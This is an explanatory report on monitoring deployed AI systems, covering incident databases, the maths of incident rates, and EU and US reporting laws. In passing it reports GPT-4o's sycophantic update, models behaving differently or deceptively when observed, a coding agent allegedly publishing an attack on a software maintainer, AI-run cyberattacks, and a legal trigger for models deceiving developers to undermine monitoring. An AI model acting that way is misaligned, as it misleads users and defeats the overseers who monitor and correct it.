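# Monitoring deployed AI systems: incident trends, misuse trends and risk tiers

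## What does it mean to monitor an AI system after release?

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring how an artificial intelligence (AI) system behaves while people are using it, what they do with it, and what harm follows. Developers use their own usage logs, researchers use news reports and surveys, and governments rely partly on reports that companies must file by law. They want to know how often a system causes harm or helps someone who intends harm, and whether that is getting worse. The raw data don't show either directly, because the number of reported harms also depends on how many people use the system and how many harms anyone notices.

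Monitoring draws on several sources of evidence. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, in *Position* (2024), argued that governments should connect information on where companies build models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. With only one of these kinds of information, governments would have to guess how use is linked to harm.

### Why tests before release are not enough

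Developers now routinely test models before release. These tests matter, especially for abilities too dangerous to discover only after release. But they take place in controlled settings and, as *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out, rely on assumptions about how users will behave.

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model behind the chatbot ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI, its developer, later explained that its offline evaluations had generally looked good, as had its A/B tests, in which a small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. People tend to like sycophancy, so testing whether they liked the model was a poor way to detect the fault. OpenAI believed that changes to the training rewards had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy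 in check, and that feedback from users had probably made the model more agreeable still. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the behaviour worse. OpenAI withdrew the update. No test panel resembles ChatGPT's user population, which then numbered 500 million people a week "across every culture and context", according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The setting in which a system operates can also change. A deployed system draws on outside data sources and exchanges messages with other automated systems, which is one reason testing in advance cannot fully anticipate its behaviour, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). Longer tasks add to the difficulty. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a long-running model had exposed failures that its existing tests missed, and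 that it had paused access.

Scale also matters, because a model may give only safe answers in a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests, as *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) noted. If a model produces some harmful answer once in ten million requests, a test of 10,000 requests has about one chance in a thousand of producing it even once, while a billion requests from the public will produce it about a hundred times.

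The models themselves create two further difficulties. The same input can produce different outputs, so a model that passes a test may still fail it later. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

### What there is to monitor, and what is missing

Both of those difficulties appear in the broadest official survey of the field, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The report defines monitoring as any measurement of a system that is at least partly in operation, and divides it into six categories. The right-hand column of the table below gives one difficulty that practitioners or the literature raised in each category.

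| Category | What the monitor asks | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Noticing slow decline or "drift" in performance |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs lie scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Usage data reveal little about what users intend |
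| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | A model may behave deceptively under observation |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws, rules and policies? | Few organisations track breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Nobody can easily follow a model whose weights are public |

Incident monitoring has no row of its own because Rao and colleagues treat it as a method that applies across the categories. Misuse falls mainly under security, though breaching a developer's usage policy is also a compliance matter.

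Rao and colleagues' main finding is that although people across the industry agree that monitoring is necessary, best practices, validated methods and even common terms are still at an early stage. Practitioners told them they had no trusted standards for judging their methods and tools. One said that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and others did not know what their organisation planned to do with the anomalies it found. Metrics differ so much between uses that a common monitoring platform is hard to build. Inspecting conversations more closely gives finer detail but reduces users' privacy. Some participants also complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on what the news covers.

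This evidence is qualitative. The researchers sorted excerpts from 87 papers and remarks from three workshops held in April and May 2025. They stopped collecting papers in June 2025. The evidence is a good guide to what practitioners said they were missing at that time, but it does not measure how well any particular company monitors its systems.

### Incidents, hazards, near misses and misuse

The missing vocabulary is the easiest of these gaps to narrow. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, proposed definitions in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) after reviewing more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. It defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be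 to people's health (including mental health), the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm.

The OECD wording includes development because a company can do harm before release, for instance by infringing copyright when it trains a model. Monitoring released systems needs only a narrower definition, in which an **incident** is an event where the use or failure of an AI system caused harm. A **hazard** is an event or condition involving an AI system that could plausibly have led to harm but did not.

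A hospital might use an AI system to draft prescriptions. If the system writes a dose ten times too high, a nurse gives it, and the patient falls ill, that is an incident. If the hospital's engineers discover that the system confuses milligrams with micrograms for a drug that no doctor there has ordered yet, they have found a hazard.

Now suppose the system writes the tenfold dose and a pharmacist catches it at the counter. This is a **near miss**, a hazard in which a harmful sequence began and a safeguard or luck stopped it. Perset and Aranda also classify near misses as hazards. It is useful to distinguish near misses from hazards like the units bug because they show how far a real failure progressed and what stopped it, not only that a failure was possible.

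**Misuse** is deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm or break the law, for example when a clerk at the same hospital has the system forge opioid prescriptions to sell. The OECD's word "use" also covers unintentional misuse, which this definition excludes. Misuse overlaps with the other terms because it is defined by the user's intent, while they are defined by what happened. The clerk's misuse leads to an incident if the forged prescriptions reach buyers who overdose, but it is a near miss if a filter stops the clerk halfway. Counts of misuse attempts and incidents can therefore differ greatly without either being wrong.

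### Three factors behind every count

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's own monitor hold only incidents that somebody noticed and wrote down. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, and Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, identify the same three quantities that such a count mixes together. Written as an equation:

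recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × reporting propensity

**Exposure** is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven, conversations held or tasks run. The **incident rate**, or harm per exposure, is the number of incidents divided by exposure. **Reporting propensity** is the chance that an incident is noticed and recorded. Exposure times the incident rate gives the number of incidents that happened, and multiplying that by reporting propensity gives the number recorded. This equation is true by definition, provided that the recorded count contains no duplicates or false reports.

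Invented figures for a chatbot show what the equation does.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (conversations) | 10 million | 40 million | × 4 |
| Incidents per million conversations | 20 | 10 | × 0.5 |
| Incidents that happened | 200 | 400 | × 2 |
| Reporting propensity | 10% | 15% | × 1.5 |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 60 | × 3 |

Recorded incidents tripled, from 20 to 60, while the true rate of incidents per conversation halved. A newspaper that saw only the bottom row would report that the product was out of control. An analyst who also knew that conversations had grown from 10 million to 40 million would calculate that recorded incidents fell from 2 to 1.5 per million conversations. That is the right direction, but it shows a fall of a quarter instead of a half, because better reporting raised the recorded count. The actual number of incidents doubled, which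 is what matters to a hospital that has to treat the victims.

Reporting propensity can also fall. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) observes that public attention to AI brings more reports to the AI Incident Database, but that individual incidents may attract less coverage as the technology becomes routine. If the propensity in the example had dropped to 4%, the database would have gained only 16 entries in the second year, and harm would have appeared to decline when it had actually doubled.

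Exposure is easier to observe than reporting propensity, at least for the company that runs the system, but someone still has to choose the unit of exposure. One could divide the number of harmful answers about suicide by all conversations or only by those in which a user raises the subject, and the two rates measure different things. Deliberate harm is even harder to measure because attackers do not disclose their activity and their failed attempts usually go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues therefore could not classify the trend in either cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

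A rate by itself also doesn't show which of two systems is safer. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of California, where companies testing self-driving cars had to report their mileage and their "disengagements" from autonomous mode. Companies chose different vehicles, roads and testing strategies, so a low disengagement rate might reflect a good system or an easy route. The reports work well enough as a record of each company's activity, which is what the state collected them for.

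### Level and growth

A trend's **level** (how high the measured quantity is now) is easy to confuse with its **growth** (how fast that quantity is changing). A harm that went from two cases to eight has quadrupled but is still rare, while one that has held steady at 100,000 cases a year does far more damage.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations between American users and chatbots involved a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of those the system encouraged the person or failed to discourage them. Such conversations rose about threefold, from roughly 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The harmful ones rose by a factor of about 1.7, from 2.4 million to 4 million. Harm per exposure therefore fell from about 60% to about 33%, even though the level of harm rose.

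These estimates hardly depend on how readily people report incidents, since they start from usage figures rather than recorded incidents. But the researchers applied OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot, and the entire estimated fall in harm per exposure comes from OpenAI's own grading of its successive models' responses. If rival products improved less, the true decline was smaller. The researchers rate their confidence as medium.

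Growth is often safer to estimate than level. If a database catches one incident in ten in both years, its level is wrong by a factor of ten, but its growth is exactly right because the error cancels when one year's count is divided by the other's. This works only if the error is the same in both years. In the invented example the error changed, so the database showed growth by a factor of three when the true factor was two.

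### Sorting harms and sorting models

Governments and developers usually sort things into classes and assign a response to each class, rather than acting on a number alone. They classify two kinds of object this way.

Researchers sort types of harm, such as fraud with cloned voices, by the record of incidents and exposure so far. Many models may contribute to a single type of harm. Abraham and colleagues, for instance, place each harm in one of six phases borrowed from public health, which distinguish a fast-growing harm from one that has settled at a high level.

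Developers and regulators sort models into risk tiers by what the models could do, based mostly on tests of ability. The tiers are separated by capability thresholds, which are defined abilities at which stronger safeguards become necessary. A model can be placed in the highest tier on the day of its release, even if it has caused no incidents. A record of past harm would be little use for this sorting, because a new model has none and the harms that worry regulators most may never have occurred.

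A **risk tier** is a category of models that carries a fixed set of safeguards or duties, so that the response to a risk is decided in advance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in established risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage and judges later findings against them. Tiers apply the same idea to models. Suppose a developer has already decided that a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen needs strict access controls. A test result showing that ability should then trigger the controls, and the developer has less room to talk itself out of them in the week before a launch.

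Monitoring still helps planners know what to guard against, because records from deployed models show how people have tried to misuse them. Ziosi and colleagues note that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

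## What do public incident databases count, and how close are they to the truth?

Most published figures on AI incidents come from collections of news reports. A case is counted only if a journalist wrote about it and an editor or a program then selected it. These collections therefore show what kinds of harm occur but give poor estimates of how often. For most harms, it is impossible to measure how far off the estimates are, because no complete record exists for comparison. California's register of crashes involving self-driving cars is an exception. When researchers compared it with the best-known incident database, the two were barely correlated.

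### How a news report becomes an incident

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is an open collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or came close to it. It started in 2020, and anyone can submit a report. Human editors check each submission against a set threshold of AI involvement. According to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, this process produces better records than automated collection, but it is slower and favours English-language media and prominent cases.

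Editors give each new event an ID and file further reports about it under the same ID, so a crash that fifty newspapers cover counts as one incident. In October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to Abraham and colleagues. Self-driving cars attract more coverage than most subjects, with 565 reports on 75 incidents.

Deciding what counts as one event takes judgement. In February 2026 an AI coding agent allegedly published a blog post attacking a maintainer of Matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, who had closed the agent's proposed code change. The editors recorded this as incident 1373. The news site Ars Technica later retracted its article about the affair, which had reportedly presented AI-generated text as quotations from the maintainer. The editors recorded that separately as incident 1392. Two IDs seem reasonable because different systems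 failed and harmed the maintainer in different ways, but another editor might have filed the whole story under one.

The incidents also differ enormously in scale, though each adds one to the yearly total. In incident 1485, a woman in Guelph, Ontario, reportedly lost $14,000 to a deepfake cryptocurrency scam. In incident 1585, the chat platform Discord reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake because its automated moderation misjudged harmless images. Some entries are near misses rather than incidents in the sense used here. In incident 1374, an automated sepsis alert reportedly prompted staff to start giving a dialysis patient fluids that might have been harmful, and a clinician stepped in.

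### Late additions and editorial batches

Editors number an entry when they add it, which can be years after the event, so a rise in new IDs doesn't necessarily mean a rise in incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) listed 109 new IDs for February to April 2026, and Atherton's next roundup listed 148 for May to July, an increase of 36%. Part of the later batch came from old news coverage that nobody had processed before. Of its first 122 entries, only 41 have an incident date in May, June or July 2026. The others are older, and one goes back to January 2020.

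Kosovo shows what this does to the figures. Reports of AI-generated videos around an election there led Atherton to read the local press and work backwards through earlier cases that foreign media had ignored. At least 15 of the new entries concern Kosovo, and 14 of those fall in the category for political influence operations, which has 25 entries in all. The corresponding category in the previous batch had 16. One editor's decision to look closely at one country thus accounts for the whole apparent rise in political manipulation, since without Kosovo the later figure would be 11. (Even that comparison isn't clean, because the earlier batch had its own cluster from searches of Balkan news and fact-checking sites, which turned up scam advertisements from 2023 and 2024.)

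Entries about physical systems such as robotaxis and delivery robots rose from 7 to 18 between the same two batches, and here too the editors had been collecting older cases. Atherton warned readers not to treat such concentrations as measures of how often harm occurred in a country or involved a particular company. The searches improve the archive by adding cases that people who don't read the original language would otherwise miss, but they also make quarterly totals hard to compare.

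Yearly totals have the same weakness. Stanford HAI reported 233 AIID incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. The total had stayed below 100 a year until 2022. Yet at least 37 of the entries that editors added between May and July 2026 describe events from 2025, so the 2025 total by event date was still growing in mid-2026. Counting by entry date instead partly measures how much time the editors had. Recorded incidents have still clearly risen, and Booth (2026) reported in TIME that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. The increase can't show whether AI became more dangerous to use, because use grew as well.

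Editors can only add what journalists cover, and journalists' interests change. An analysis on the AI Incident Database's site found that reports about self-driving vehicles kept growing after 2018, while coverage of incidents with robots fell sharply. By 2019, journalists' attention had shifted towards systems that affect many people at once, such as predictive policing. A fall in robot entries over those years may reflect safer robots or less press interest.

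People easily overlook these limits when the figures are quoted outside the database. In early 2026, an AIID roundup described deepfake fraud as a default business model. Four days later, a headline in *The Guardian* said that a study had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Abraham and colleagues point out that the "study" was a blog post. They take the episode as a sign that the public strongly wants someone to declare which harms are growing, and that anyone who does so needs to be careful.

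### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD collects cases with almost no human editing. Its monitor starts from Event Registry, a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and gathers articles about the same happening into "events". As the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains, about 1,000 of these events a day have to do with AI. The software then works through them as follows:

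1. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to any harm. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
2. The models repeat the exercise on each article, and the most common label wins. If two of an incident's three articles describe only a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
3. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and notes details such as the country, the type of harm and its severity, using three articles from high-ranking outlets.
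4. The software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar. The model decides whether the new event belongs with one of them or needs an entry of its own.

The OECD monitor keeps around ten events a day. The same OECD page gives an average of 30 a day, but ten fits better with the monthly totals published by Stanford HAI, which peaked at 435 in January 2026 and had a six-month average of 326. The monitor therefore records about as many cases in a month as the AIID does in a year. It works in many languages and doesn't rely on submissions.

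Automation also introduces errors. The OECD's software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. A lawsuit that returns to the news every few months could therefore produce several entries, whereas an AIID editor would file each new article under the original incident number. The method also changed in November 2024, when language models replaced an older machine-learning system. The OECD has been relabelling earlier entries to match, but until it finishes, any trend line that spans that date combines counts made by two different methods.

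A bigger difference is that the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* counts warnings about AI as hazards. It held about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. Of the 17 entries at the top of its list, all from two days, nine were hazards, and seven of those were warnings. For example, Elon Musk had said in interviews that AI might wipe out humanity, the Greek prime minister had talked to students about deepfakes, and Denmark's central bank had pointed to risks for the financial system. The software classified the warnings as hazards on the grounds that each article described a harm that could plausibly happen. But a speech about risk is not an event in which an AI system could have hurt someone, and more speeches in a month would raise the count. Seventeen entries are too few to estimate the share of warnings in the whole collection, but they are enough to show that the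 figure of 435 should not be read as a count of harms.

Two of the eight incidents in the same group were copyright disputes over how companies trained their models, so they give no information about what the models did after release.

The OECD says on its website that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This decline is only partly reassuring. Dividing by AI news roughly corrects for the press's growing interest in AI, which affects how likely incidents are to be reported, but it doesn't correct for exposure, because the number of articles about AI doesn't measure how many people use it. If newspapers doubled their coverage of AI companies' stock prices, incidents would make up a smaller share of AI news even if AI were no safer.

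Comparisons between harms have the same problem. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted the monitor's reports into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks and health, and found that some themes' shares of the coverage grew, some shrank, and others rose and fell. Because the shares add up to 100%, a surge of stories about synthetic media lowers the share of privacy stories even if privacy violations are as common as before.

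### Classifying incidents with a language model

Neither total is very informative until the incidents are sorted by type, such as fraud or car crashes, and by severity. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the AIID's entries. The model applies two classification schemes from MIT's repository of AI risks. One covers causes, such as whether a person or an AI system caused the harm and whether it was deliberate, and the other covers types of harm. The tracker also rates severity.

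Simon Mylius and Jamie Bernardi gave two reasons on the AI Incident Database's site for using a model to classify incident reports. There could soon be more reports than people can classify by hand, and a model can reclassify the entire collection whenever researchers change their categories. This matters for trends because old and new cases are then classified in the same way. Mylius and Bernardi added the condition that the quality of the analysis must be acceptable.

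Checking that would require having people label a sample without seeing the model's answers, then measuring how often the two agree beyond chance. Abraham and colleagues used 75 vehicle cases drawn from the AIID by its automatic categories, and these give a rougher idea of what can go wrong. One concerned Waze, a navigation app for human drivers, and a wildfire. It probably entered the set because "autonomous vehicles" was the nearest available category.

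The data on severity were worse. The researchers relied on the closest thing they had to a severity score, a rating of each case's overall impact from a national-security point of view. It classed 33 cases as negligible, 39 as minor, 3 as substantial and none as severe. Yet the period included the death of a Tesla driver using Autopilot in 2016 and the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test car in 2018. Two of the three "substantial" cases were the Waze episode and allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. The researchers concluded that the rating captured social or regulatory impact rather than injury. It therefore can't be used to tell whether crashes were becoming more serious.

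### Counting AI-assisted cyberattacks

A narrower collection can deal with doubtful cases more openly. *AI Hacking Incidents* gathers published reports of cyberattacks since 2023 in which the attackers used AI or credibly seem to have done so. By 17 November 2026 it listed 289 attacks, each with a grade for the strength of the evidence:

| Grade | What the evidence consists of | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
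| Confirmed | The victim, a government, the model's provider or the main investigator states that attackers used AI and has evidence, such as recovered prompts | 146 |
| Strong | A credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces, such as code that a language model appears to have written | 110 |
| Suspected | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin or second-hand | 33 |

The yearly counts are 5 for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. The number of these attacks in which AI did some of the attacking itself, instead of only helping a person, grew faster, from none in 2024 to 13 in 2025 and 79 in 2026.

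By its own description, the site counts published reports, which are not the same as what happened. Only 57 of the 289 attacks were reported by two or more independent publishers, while 201 were reported by one and 31 are known only through another incident database. If two databases agree about one of those 31, one may be repeating the other. A single announcement can also change a year's total. All five attacks dated to February 2024 involve named hacking groups using ChatGPT, as one would expect if a company had disclosed several cases at once, and they make up almost a fifth of that year's count.

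Investigators' habits have probably changed too. A security firm that has learned to recognise code written by a language model will find more of it, including in kinds of attack where it went unnoticed in 2023. It's hard to believe that better detection explains all of a 35-fold increase in three years, especially as the models became far better at hacking over the same period. But the counts alone don't show how much of the increase comes from more attacks and how much from more searching. Only 33 of the 289 cases are graded as suspected, which is slight evidence that the growth isn't just a fashion for blaming AI.

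### The test against California's crash reports

Companies that test self-driving cars on California's public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and their mileage once a year, or face penalties. Because these reports don't depend on news coverage, Abraham and colleagues used them as a proxy for the truth and examined how much of it someone could have learned from the AIID.

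The AI Incident Database (AIID) recorded between 0 and 4 vehicle incidents a month, while the DMV's files had as many as 22 collisions a month. Even if every one of the AIID's 75 incidents matched one of the 793 DMV reports, the database would have caught fewer than one in ten. It could still be a guide to growth if the share it caught stayed the same.

The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.123, where 1 means that they move in step and 0 means that they are unrelated. One series therefore accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Newspapers may take time to report a crash, so the researchers also shifted the AIID series by up to six months in either direction. The correlation was highest at a delay of two months, at 0.199, but no shift gave a statistically significant result.

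They then assigned each month to one of their six phases, once from the AIID's counts and once from the DMV's. The two assignments agreed in 15.3% of months. Chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%, because some phases are more common than others. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa expresses how much of the possible improvement on chance was achieved:

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

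A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. Much of the disagreement arises because the AIID has so few cases. It recorded no incident in 46 of the 85 months, and those months could not match because the DMV phases included no month without a collision. In the other 39 months, the labels agreed 13 times, or a third of the time. This is better than the overall figure but still poor. The researchers found that the months in the AIID's most common phase were spread almost evenly across all the DMV phases.

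(The paper gives the period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, not 85. Its percentages work out only for 85, so the mistake is probably in the dates.)

The researchers also ran an algorithm that looks for dates when the average level of a series shifts. It found five such dates in the DMV record and three in the AIID, and only two were the same.

| Turning point | DMV collisions | AIID incidents |
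|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Yes | No |
| February 2021 | Yes | Yes |
| December 2021 | Yes | No |
| October 2022 | No | Yes |
| August 2023 | Yes | No |
| November 2024 | Yes | Yes |

Abraham and colleagues link the missing dates to changes in testing during the pandemic and to the suspension of Cruise, then one of the two largest robotaxi operators in the state. Cruise stopped operating after one of its cars reportedly struck a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet in October 2023. Its collisions in the DMV record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AIID, average incidents rose slightly over the next six months, which the researchers attribute to the burst of press coverage, although the rise was well within the range of chance. Someone relying on the AIID would not have seen that a major source of crashes had left the roads.

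Part of the mismatch comes more from differences in scope than from reporting. The AIID series included Teslas, which a human driver supervises, and incidents outside California, while the DMV record covers only companies testing in the state. The DMV also counts every collision, even minor ones, whereas journalists pick out the dramatic ones. A fairer comparison would have matched only AIID incidents involving Californian test vehicles with the more serious DMV collisions. The agreement might then have been better, but it would also have been harder to measure with so few AIID cases left.

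### The trend per mile

The researchers used the mileage reports to estimate an incident rate. Between December 2020 and November 2024, companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, and the AIID recorded 39 vehicle incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The number of incidents stayed roughly flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. The researchers took this as a sign that the number of incidents was explained by growing deployment rather than by the vehicles becoming more dangerous.

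The evidence for a decline is thin. The p-value of the trend is 0.274, which means that if the true rate had not changed, random variation would still produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time. The estimated fall over four years is about 1.1 incidents per million miles, against an average of 1.67, but there are too few incidents to distinguish a fall of even that size from noise.

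The rate also combines incidents and miles that don't match. The miles were driven in California, but some of the incidents happened elsewhere, as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge. The incidents also come from the AIID, which their own comparison had just shown to be unreliable. Dividing the DMV's collisions by the DMV's miles would have been a much better guide to whether the cars were getting safer.

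### Can expert readers do better?

Abraham and colleagues still see value in the database. They argue that statistical analysis leaves out most of what it contains, since each entry comes with news reports that a knowledgeable person can read. In their summary for ICML, a machine-learning conference, they claim that expert reading recovered boundaries between periods that the statistics had missed.

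The researchers first set aside the Teslas and looked at where the remaining incidents took place, which let them focus on California. They assumed that companies don't knowingly make their cars more dangerous, so changes in the number of incidents must come mainly from changes in miles driven. They then searched the reports for signs of companies entering or leaving the state. An early Waymo collision in February 2016 marked the start of the risk in California, a Cruise crash in June 2022 marked that company's expansion, and the dragging of a pedestrian in October 2023 marked its exit. The researchers say this identified two of the most important turning points in the DMV record, apparently those of December 2021 and August 2023.

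Cruise's exit is a real success for this method. It falls within two months of a turning point in the DMV data, and the algorithm found no turning point near that date in the AIID. The other match is six months apart, and the researchers didn't set a rule beforehand for how close the dates had to be. With three chosen events and five turning points over six years, one or two near matches could easily occur by chance.

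A more serious problem is that the researchers themselves served as the experts. They had the DMV record for their own comparison, and Cruise's rise and fall was famous long before they wrote. They left out the companies' safety reports so as to rely on the AIID alone, but nobody can set aside what they already know about the outcome. Someone who knows that Cruise shut down in October 2023 will naturally pick that month's incident as the important one, out of dozens that might have looked just as significant at the time.

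Abraham and colleagues' assumption that changes in incidents must come from changes in mileage also limits their findings. Their method can show when companies put more cars on the road, but not when the cars became less safe. They concede that they identified shifts in deployment and not in underlying risk. If a software update made every car slightly worse at noticing cyclists, the method would not detect it.

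A proper test would give the AIID entries to specialists who had never seen the official figures and have them write down when they thought the risk had changed, before comparing those dates with the figures. Californian robotaxis are now too well known for this, so the test would need another kind of AI harm that companies must by law report along with the amount of use. The researchers know of no other record like this.

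## Which incidents must be reported to authorities?

Companies learn of failures that the press never covers, so a legal duty to report them to authorities could fill much of the gap in press-based databases. Three laws impose such a duty for AI in general: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Other rules cover a single product, such as California's crash-reporting rules for self-driving cars. The three general laws focus on severe events. None requires a company's incident reports to state how much people used the system, so the reports alone aren't enough to calculate an incident rate.

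The EU has two separate reporting duties, one for AI systems in sensitive uses and one for the most capable general-purpose models.

| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
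| Trigger | A "serious incident" (four kinds of harm) | A "serious incident" | A "critical safety incident" (four kinds of event) | The same four kinds of event |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
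| Who receives it | National market surveillance authorities, which notify the European Commission | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Totals | No duty to publish | No duty to publish | Yearly summary to the Legislature and Governor from 1 January 2027 | Yearly summary to the Governor and legislative leaders from 1 January 2028 |
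| In force in December 2026? | Mostly postponed, disputed for some products | Yes | Yes | No, from 1 January 2027 |

### What triggers a report in Europe

Under the AI Act, a provider is the company that puts an AI system on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it. High-risk systems include those used in sensitive areas such as employment and law enforcement, and those built into regulated products such as medical devices. *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident. If the facts are still unclear, the provider can send an incomplete report first.

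A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The clause on fundamental rights makes this definition much broader than the American ones. Recruitment software that unlawfully rejected women would probably qualify, although it injured nobody. However, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the definition covers only harm that has happened and leaves out near misses. If a pharmacist catches an AI system's tenfold dosing error before the patient takes the drug, the provider does not have to report it.

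When an AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73 of the EU's AI Act limits reports to breaches of fundamental rights. The EU's rules for medical devices already cover injuries, so companies don't have to report the same injury twice. A total of Article 73 reports would therefore leave out many of the patients whom AI harmed, possibly including some who died.

Incidents could also be overcounted. A provider reports to the authority of each member state where an incident occurred, and each authority must then notify the Commission. If one faulty update hurt people in five countries, the Commission could receive five notifications about it.

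*Article 55* covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models whose abilities or reach could significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety or society as a whole. Their providers must track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The article sets no deadline in days. Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which includes a commitment on reporting serious incidents. Article 55 reports go to the AI Office, while Article 73 reports go to national authorities. Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement for anyone to combine the two or share them with the public.

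### What triggers a report in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, which are those that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
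2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

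These definitions exclude events that most people would expect a government to hear about. Under this law, a developer need not report the theft of its model weights unless someone is hurt. The bill's whistleblower chapter uses a broader definition that also covers thefts leading to property damage. Harm spread over many users is also unlikely to qualify, because the threshold applies to a single incident. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots mishandled suicidal users in 4 million conversations in 2025, but these conversations would probably not count as one reportable event. Sidhu and colleagues list counting such dispersed harm among the field's unsolved problems.

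Only the fourth kind of event requires no injury or damage, which makes it the closest to a near miss. It may well produce most of the early reports. Whether an event qualifies depends heavily on the developer's judgement, since two companies could see the same deceptive behaviour and disagree about whether it materially increased a catastrophic risk. As with AI-assisted cyberattacks, a rise in these reports could reflect closer inspection as well as more incidents.

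New York adopted California's four triggers. An earlier version of its law set thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. New York's deadline is 72 hours, much shorter than California's. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), that period can begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

California and New York both require every frontier developer to report, but the civil penalties for not reporting apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, sets $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

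### What had taken effect by December 2026

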